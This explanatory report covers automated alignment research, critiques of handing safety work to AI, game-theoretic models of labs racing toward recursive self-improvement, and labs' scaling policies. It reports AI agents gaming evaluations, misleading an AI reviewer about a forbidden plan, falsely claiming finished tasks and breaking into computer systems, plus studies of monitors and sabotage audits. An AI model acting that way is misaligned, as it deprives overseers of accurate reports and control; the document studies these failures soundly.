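The labs' main answer to these problems is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the research that makes AI safe. OpenAI announced such a plan in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike now works on the idea at Anthropic, and Pachocki counts it among OpenAI's most urgent goals.

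In experiments from 2026, AI agents did alignment research very well when a computer could score the results. Much alignment research can't be scored this way, and there is little evidence yet that AI agents can do it well.

### How the plan would work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version before criticising it. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The plan goes roughly like this:

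1. People build an AI that can do useful alignment research, and confirm that it isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. This AI and human researchers work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, and gather evidence that the successor isn't scheming either.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the successor joins the research and helps to align the next model.
4. People hand over more of the work each time, and most of it once AI does every part better than they do.

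Having AI systems do the safety research is attractive because people would only have to align a system about as good at research as they are, rather than work out today how to align a superintelligence. It may also be the only way to keep up, because safety research will fall behind if AI speeds up capability research while people do all the safety research themselves.

For AI systems to do the safety research themselves, the first one has to be trustworthy enough not to sabotage the work that later models build on, and people have to be able to check its results. Safety research also has to advance at least as fast as capability research, or the lab will have a successor before it knows how to align it. A lab could meet that last condition by slowing its capability research, if it were willing to.

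### The weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic tested a small part of the plan in an experiment it published in April 2026. The question was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People will be in the weaker model's position if AI becomes smarter than they are.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small open model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled the examples, making some mistakes, and the student trained on those labels. A student that copies its teacher learns the mistakes too, so a good training method gets the student to use its greater ability to judge correctly where the teacher was wrong.

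The researchers measured success by how much of a performance gap the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. In the example above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

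This is an impressive result, but the comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they had about 110 hours, roughly a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to do well on the test data.

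People also chose the problem, built the tests and decided how to score them, which is the part of the work that is hardest to automate. They gave each agent a different rough starting direction. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the problem it picked is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

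Even so, the agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. In the coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but agents ran the programs to find out. Agents also worked out some correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified such entries.

The best method worked fairly well on new kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made the student worse at coding. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been due to chance.

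Wen and colleagues say the method failed because it relied on how strongly the student already preferred one reply to the other, and on Anthropic's real data those preferences were too weak to help. They suspect they didn't draw the preferences out well, because they tried only the simplest way of asking. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes one that had recovered 78% of the gap, not 97%. A single failed attempt with a lesser method is weak evidence against the whole approach. But Anthropic draws from it the general warning that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

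### Can a weaker model align a stronger one?

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came closer to what the plan requires. In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving harmful answers to disguised requests. For all ten, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

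The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The study is good evidence that trial and error works when agents can make many attempts and have a score to aim at, but much weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas.

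In the most relevant part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

That is one successful step of the kind the plan needs, though an easy one. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only failures that people had already identified. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a month's progress at the rate Anthropic reported in April. Smaller gaps make each step safer but require more steps. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, as they would have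 to in a self-improving loop.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight attempts they misled the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, according to the study, these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might have escaped it.

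### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail disastrously even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Before using a successor, a lab needs an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to give the successor a chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.
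3. These judgements have no clear standard of success, and people are often bad at them.
4. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI systems carry it out.
5. Errors by AI will probably be harder to catch. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people overlook. AI may also make mistakes no person would make, produce more than anyone can review, or use arguments people can't follow.
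6. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors. In alignment, a lab might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

AI therefore has to make these judgements well the first time, and human approval is an unreliable way to train it for that. One alternative is to train it on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but this is hard to confirm if people can't judge the harder tasks. Another is to break a hard judgement into pieces that people can check, but some pieces will still be matters of judgement, and somebody has to combine them.

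Evidence from several safety tests is hard to combine because the tests may share an assumption. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and it passes ten tests that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. But if they all rest on the same assumption, so that a scheming model that passes one passes them all, the other nine tests add no evidence and the chance falls only to 1 in 3.

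There is some evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so using several reviewers helps. But if the eleven systems and settings tested had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error less than once on average. They all missed seven, and each was an omission, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reviewer should have asked about.

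Bowkis and colleagues also cite misleading work by current models. When Claude Opus 4.7 faced impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The prediction that they will become harder to catch is plausible, but nobody has measured whether they do. The argument does establish that a large body of favourable research, even if it has passed human review, could be a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

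### The last alignment work people do

Conitzer has a simpler objection to handing all alignment research to AI. If AI does all of it from some point on, then building that AI is the last alignment work people do. Once the process is running without them, the system they started with is either aligned with humanity or not. Conitzer doubts that people can do this last work well without a clear picture of the outcomes they are worried about.

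He considers one possible exception, in which the AI simulates people so faithfully that it can keep consulting them. Nobody can build such a simulation today, and a less faithful one would rely on the AI's own model of what people want, which is what the alignment work was supposed to get right.

This is a strong objection to full handover, but not to getting help from AI, which Conitzer favours. If a lab is going to start recursive self-improvement (RSI) anyway, he thinks automated alignment research is better than nothing, though relying on it to keep people safe would be a "Hail Mary". He has the impression that even its passionate supporters don't feel ready for RSI today.

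### What the defenders say

Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argues that they could check its work because it would be in their own field and at about their own level.

Leike also thinks much of the research can be made measurable, as Anthropic did with the weak-to-strong problem. Where AI lacks research taste, a lab could have it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. He was encouraged that Anthropic's models had behaved much better in automated audits over 2025, often after simple changes to their training. But he said this before Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Leike acknowledges that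 his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without a clear score and made little progress on them.

One reader replied that such tasks can't be separated from the rest. An AI that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody has time to check every choice. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and then repeating an experiment would only make people more confident in a wrong answer.

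Pachocki's defence is that progress on alignment and monitoring at OpenAI has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". He gives two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer, was essential to the first AI assistants. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only when models learned to reason in writing. He also doubts that researchers will soon have a good theory of how models generalise from their training, at least without help from more powerful AI.

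If he is right, a lab can't finish the safety research first and then build more capable models. His examples support this, but they also show a risk. A safety method that depends on one generation of AI may not last into the next, and its replacement may not arrive in time. Monitoring of written reasoning, for example, arrived with reasoning models and is already becoming less reliable.

Pachocki does not want a full handover. He sees keeping people involved in the improvement process as the core challenge of automating AI research, and he accepts that alignment may not keep up with intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Conitzer also thinks people need to stay involved, but is more doubtful that they could if the process took off, because it might be too fast or too complex for them even if the AI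 tried to help.

### What would show that the plan works?

One good test would be to plant errors in AI-written safety research and see whether reviewers find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed testing safety researchers this way without telling them about the errors. If the researchers missed fairly simple errors, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. The author now thinks the original design mostly doesn't work, but others have run similar tests.

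Early results give reason for caution. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people carried out 104 audits and had trouble spotting deliberate sabotage.

AI may be able to help people check safety research. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Reviewers with only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors, while those who could also question an AI auditor found 3.5. Each group had only four people, but the difference is large. The auditor's access to the complete research record probably mattered a lot, since AI auditors in a separate test were far less accurate when they had only the final report. A lab that wants its safety research checked should therefore keep full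 records and give them to the people checking it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while people, with AI help, try to find them. It would also help to have a different company's model do the checking, because it might not share the first model's blind spots. However, planted errors may be easier to find than the ones AI makes by itself.

The plan also has to work on problems without a clear score. To test this, Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then seeing how well the agents continue the work. They also suggest using questions whose answers experts can judge but other people can't. If non-experts with AI help reached the right answers, people might be able to supervise research somewhat beyond their own ability. Success on either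 test would be more convincing than another high benchmark score, but both tests rely on experts knowing the answers, and they might not know them when a superintelligence does the research.

Finally, a lab would have to show that safety research is keeping pace with capability research. The same AI could speed up one much more than the other. Suppose people have to do 20% of safety research and 5% of capability research themselves, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. Safety research would then be 3.6 times as fast and capability research 6.9 times. Better agents would widen the difference. If AI did its share instantly, safety research would be 5 times as fast and capability research 20 times.

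Those percentages are invented, and the published data can't replace them. Anthropic's March 2026 poll found a fourfold gain in output but did not separate safety work from other research. Leike mentions an informal poll from late 2025 in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, but the poll is too old to compare with Anthropic's. METR's estimate that progress has doubled covers only capabilities.

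A lab could start by recording how long it takes to find, understand and fix each new kind of misbehaviour, and comparing this with the time between new models. If new models arrive twice as often but fixes take as long as before, safety work is falling behind, however many experiments the agents run.

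## Would competition push a lab to start it anyway?

A lab that considers recursive self-improvement (RSI) too dangerous might still start it because it expects a rival to. In game models, competition can push labs into a race that all of them would rather avoid, but the same labs, with the same interests, might all hold back if each trusted the others to do so.

### When is it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

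People often describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some people at the FAR.AI event, including the researcher Geoffrey Irving, thought this description was wrong. Conitzer built a simple game to find out when it is right.

Suppose two labs each decide whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the lab that does it and nothing to the other. Each start also does expected damage d to each lab, so d = 0.5 means harm to each lab half as large as the starter's gain. If the damages add up, each lab suffers expected damage of 2d when both start.

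If lab B holds back, lab A gets 1 − d by starting and 0 by holding back. If B starts, A gets 1 − 2d by starting and −d by holding back. Either way, starting changes A's result by 1 − d. Three outcomes follow:

- **d below 1/2:** both labs start, and both are better off than if neither had.
- **d between 1/2 and 1:** both labs start, and both are worse off. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **d above 1:** neither lab starts, because starting hurts the starter more than it helps.

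With d = 3/4, the results are as follows, with A's first in each cell:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A holds back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Promises would not be enough here, because each lab gains 1/4 by breaking its promise. The labs would need a binding agreement with a penalty larger than 1/4.

If d is 3/2, accurate information about the risk would be enough to prevent the race, without any agreement between the labs. Two labs that knew the true value of d would both hold back, but two that wrongly believed it was 3/4 would both start and end up with −2 each.

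Conitzer assumes that a rival's success neither helps nor harms a lab, and says the argument would hold even if it did. Such an effect would still change how often both labs regret starting, though not whether they start. Suppose each start took from the rival exactly what the starter gained. If both labs started, their gains and losses would cancel out, and any damage would leave them worse off, so the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for every d from 0 to 1.

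The game also leaves out people outside the labs. A lab could start because d is below 1 for the lab itself, even if those people stood to lose far more than the lab gained.

### The flammable house

A second start might add no damage. Perhaps RSI always ends in catastrophe or never does, whoever starts it, and nobody knows which. Two starts then cost each lab d, the same as one. With d = 3/2, the table becomes:

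| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A should too, because 0 is better than −1/2. But if B starts, A should also start, because −1/2 is better than −3/2. So "neither starts" and "both start" are both stable, meaning neither lab can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other to help.

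Conitzer thinks this is closer to the usual argument for starting RSI, that someone else will do it anyway. He compares it to two people who rent the two halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, a single candle in either half will burn the whole house down. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if the neighbour is already lighting candles, going without doesn't make anyone safer.

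The reasoning is sound, but Conitzer finds the situation crazy, because the natural starting point is a house with no candles. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours used to light tiny candles that never did any harm, and now the shops sell only very large ones. Similarly, AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous systems, so each expects the others to do the same with RSI. In principle, they should be able to agree on the safer choice.

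### How much trust would labs need?

Conitzer suspects that the right model lies between these two extremes, but he doesn't work it out. Suppose a second start adds a share a of the first one's damage, so two starts cost each lab (1 + a)d. If the rival holds back, a lab does best to hold back when d is above 1. If the rival starts, the lab does best to start too, as long as its gain of 1 exceeds the extra damage, ad. Both outcomes are therefore stable when

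1 < d < 1/a.

For example, let a be 0.5 and d be 1.5. If both labs start, each gets 1 − 2.25, or −1.25, which is better than the −1.5 it would get by holding back alone. If both hold back, each gets 0, which is better than the −0.5 it would get by starting alone. If d is above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

In the range where both outcomes are stable, each lab needs assurance that the other will hold back, and the amount it needs can be calculated. A lab should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival starting is below

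(d − 1) / (d × (1 − a)).

With d at 1.5 and a at 0, the limit is one-third. Two labs that each see a 30% chance of the other starting would both hold back, while two otherwise identical labs that each see a 40% chance would both start. Labs can therefore end up racing because each expects the other to. If a were 0.5, the limit would rise to two-thirds, and the labs could hold back even if they trusted each other much less.

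Extra rivals make trust harder. If a is 0, all that matters is whether any rival starts. A lab might think each of four rivals has a 10% chance of starting. If those chances are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one will start, which is enough to lead a lab with a limit of one-third to start.

### More rivals and less care

Labs also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

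A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts its safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would cut that to 20%.

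The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster, again with μ at 2 and e at 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and a team with a lead of 1 takes no risk. More teams usually make disaster more likely. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

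Several of these assumptions fail today. The race has no single finish line, and a lab in second place could also cause a disaster. Safety work doesn't always slow a lab down. Training on human feedback, one of Pachocki's examples of progress on alignment, also made the first AI assistants useful.

The teams also choose only once, without seeing what the others do, whereas labs release new AI systems every few months and watch each other closely. Some later models include repeated choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, teams choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, and unsafe teams risk being caught and earning nothing.

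The finding about closeness is better supported. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) used a different model, designed for countries, and also found that the two sides are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

### What changes when rivals can respond?

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop advancing their technology for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and pushing the technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop once the risk outweighs the extra profit. A firm is willing to stop first at that point because it knows the other will then want to stop too.

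Two rival firms may keep racing until disaster strikes if news that one has stopped travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably reckless and will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can make matters worse up to a point, because a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety, which might mean the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is a firm's top development speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety.

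Let h be the rate at which disasters strike once technology is ahead of safety, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest case, where h is constant:

- if h is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing;
- if h is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable;
- if h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

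The lower limit is the extra profit growth that firms get when both race instead of pacing. The upper limit is what one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raised g to 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms could sustain pacing even if the risk of disaster were much lower. Faster safety research therefore makes AI safer and also reduces the profit firms give up by waiting.

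Secrecy, however, makes racing more tempting, and the longer the delay in discovering it, the greater the temptation. If firms can hide new models for six months and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly raced would be three months of full-speed progress ahead by the time its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the labs could shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when a rival does and race if it cheats. Real labs can respond too, so the newer result is the better guide. However, it assumes that firms know how great the danger is and how far safety has advanced, which today's labs don't.

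People may not reason like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs over at least five rounds and analysed the choices of 338 players. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

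Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. The best predictor of an unsafe move was whether the opponent had just made one. The effect in the title is less certain, since being ahead made players significantly safer in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers turned to these patterns only after their planned comparisons found nothing. Each player's risk also fell on that player alone, whereas the damage from RSI would fall on everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that people may respond more to a rival's unsafe choices than to the size of the risk.

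### What the labs say, and what they do

Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that he doesn't necessarily think greatly accelerating this research is right for the field as a whole, and that racing at all costs seems absurd if you take the stakes seriously. His position resembles that of a lab in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each lab has reason to race even if all of them would be better off holding back.

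Other leaders sound more like players in a Stag Hunt, willing to pause if they were sure their rivals would. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a purely self-interested lab would carry on even then. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Anthropic has since written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

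Support for slowing down grew during 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea.

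These statements are encouraging but weak evidence, because a lab in a Prisoner's Dilemma gains most when others stop while it continues, so it has a strong incentive to call for restraint. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

The steps labs take to their own disadvantage are more informative. In September, Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to be worked out with other companies and governments. Anthropic has since gone somewhat further, including by delaying training, which Lotz (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

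Labs that trail the leaders make restraint harder. Musk supports pacing, but his own lab, xAI, is still trying to catch up. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only months behind. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Their players are countries, but a lab that is behind could reason the same way. An agreement among the leading labs would therefore gain them limited time unless it also covered the followers.

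### Would a lone pause only change who leads?

Anthropic argues that a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause. A pause by one lab would change who leads without creating the wider public discussion needed. A slowdown could also let the least cautious developers catch up, leaving everyone less safe.

In Conitzer's game, the claim that a lone pause would not reduce the danger means that a is close to zero. That would be right if RSI were equally dangerous in anyone's hands and for the same reason. But if two labs each started RSI, and each start had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 19%, and one lab could cut it to 10% by holding back. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, different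 labs' risks are at least partly separate, and each lab that holds back reduces the danger.

Self-interest might still lead the lab to start. If a is 0.5 and d is 1.5, a lab that starts second gains 1 and adds 0.75 to its own expected damage. Starting also adds 0.75 to its rival's expected damage and does further harm to people outside the game. A lab that gave other people's losses the same weight as its own would not start.

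A more persuasive argument for staying in front builds on Pachocki's point that people will need advanced AI to defend against other AI. If a careful lab's system could stop a careless lab's system from doing harm, a second lab starting self-improvement could reduce the total damage instead of adding to it. But the careful lab would need to have already solved alignment, and Pachocki says no lab has fully done that.

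Amodei offers another reason, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He believes this works better for a company in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is anecdotal, and the effect is more plausible for a practice that helps with recruitment than for one that would make a rival fall behind.

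If rivals copy good practices, however, they might also copy a pause. Two posts on the forum LessWrong make a case for pausing alone. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that Anthropic's reasoning ignores many possible effects of a lone pause. *anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* imagines how the world would react and concludes that the impact would be huge, though its author is persuaded that a real Anthropic pause would look different.

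Anyone can say that RSI is dangerous, but a lab that gave up billions in revenue by pausing would show that it believed its own estimate of d. Rivals and governments might then raise their estimates. No leading lab has tried a long pause alone, so nobody knows whether others would follow. They would be more likely to if they could verify that the lab had stopped.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This matters even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Take the first table, with d at 3/4, and suppose a rival has an 80% chance of starting if it sees the lab start and a 20% chance if it sees the lab hold back. Starting is then worth −0.35 to the lab on average, and holding back is worth −0.15, so a purely selfish lab should hold back. Its influence on the rival outweighs the 1/4 it would gain by starting if the rival would act the same way regardless.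 The case for pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how much influence a lab has over its rivals.

### How much time does a lead buy?

A leading lab can slow down somewhat without falling behind. If its nearest rival is three months behind and keeps moving at the same pace, the leader can stop for three months, or run at half speed for six, before the rival catches up. It could spend that time checking its models and fixing the problems it finds.

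A lab that is a few months ahead could use its lead to slow down, but safety research might need much more time than that. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Most of that time would have to come from rivals slowing down as well.

Recursive self-improvement would let a lab with a three-month lead make far more progress in that time, but its staff would still have only three months to check the results. The leading lab also has to guess how far ahead it is, because rivals keep their newest models secret. If it fears that the gap is only a few weeks, it will be reluctant to use any of its lead for safety work.

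## What do the labs' own rules say, and have they held?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written rules for what they will do when AI speeds up AI research. Each lab decides whether it has reached its own threshold and can rewrite its rules. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and in November it announced that it had met its threshold. OpenAI has interrupted its most advanced training twice since August, for about two weeks or less each time.

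### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the company can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI might cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as its best sustained pace from before AI helped much.
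2. The automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Suppose a lab normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, it would make an 81-fold gain in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not usually achieve that.

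Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress rises. If a chip shortage would have halved progress but AI made up the difference, the threshold would not be met. This rule makes sense for detecting a runaway loop. But during a chip shortage, a lab could hand most of its research over to AI without meeting the threshold, and its staff would still have trouble checking the work.

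The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board.

As an important exception, the board and the Trust must both approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the danger anyway. This is close to the argument for racing that Conitzer found strange, so Anthropic has put its strongest internal check where competition is most likely to distort its judgement.

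Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble from staff or models. It also plans ambitious security projects and more thorough alignment tests. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its models have no dangerous goals and that even its chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not.

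It does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race between secretive labs, when restraint is hardest.

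### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The rewrite of February 24, 2026 removed that promise.

Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, an argument it still makes. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened at the time, but said it "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

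This change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a promise a company expects to break is worth little, and that it is better to withdraw it openly than to break it quietly. The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, and since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report. But Anthropic met the threshold less than nine months after the rewrite, and the old policy would then have required it to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop.

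The new policy is also easy to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, and two of those amendments revised the threshold for AI research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". The second took effect a week before the assessment date for Anthropic's next risk report. Frequent revision makes the threshold a poor guarantee for outsiders, though it is understandable when nobody has measured such a thing before.

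### From "not yet" to "met"

That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14 and covered the company's models as of July 15. Much of it reads like a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Among other things, it argues that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also includes Claude's review of the argument. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company still held that the pace of AI research had not doubled.

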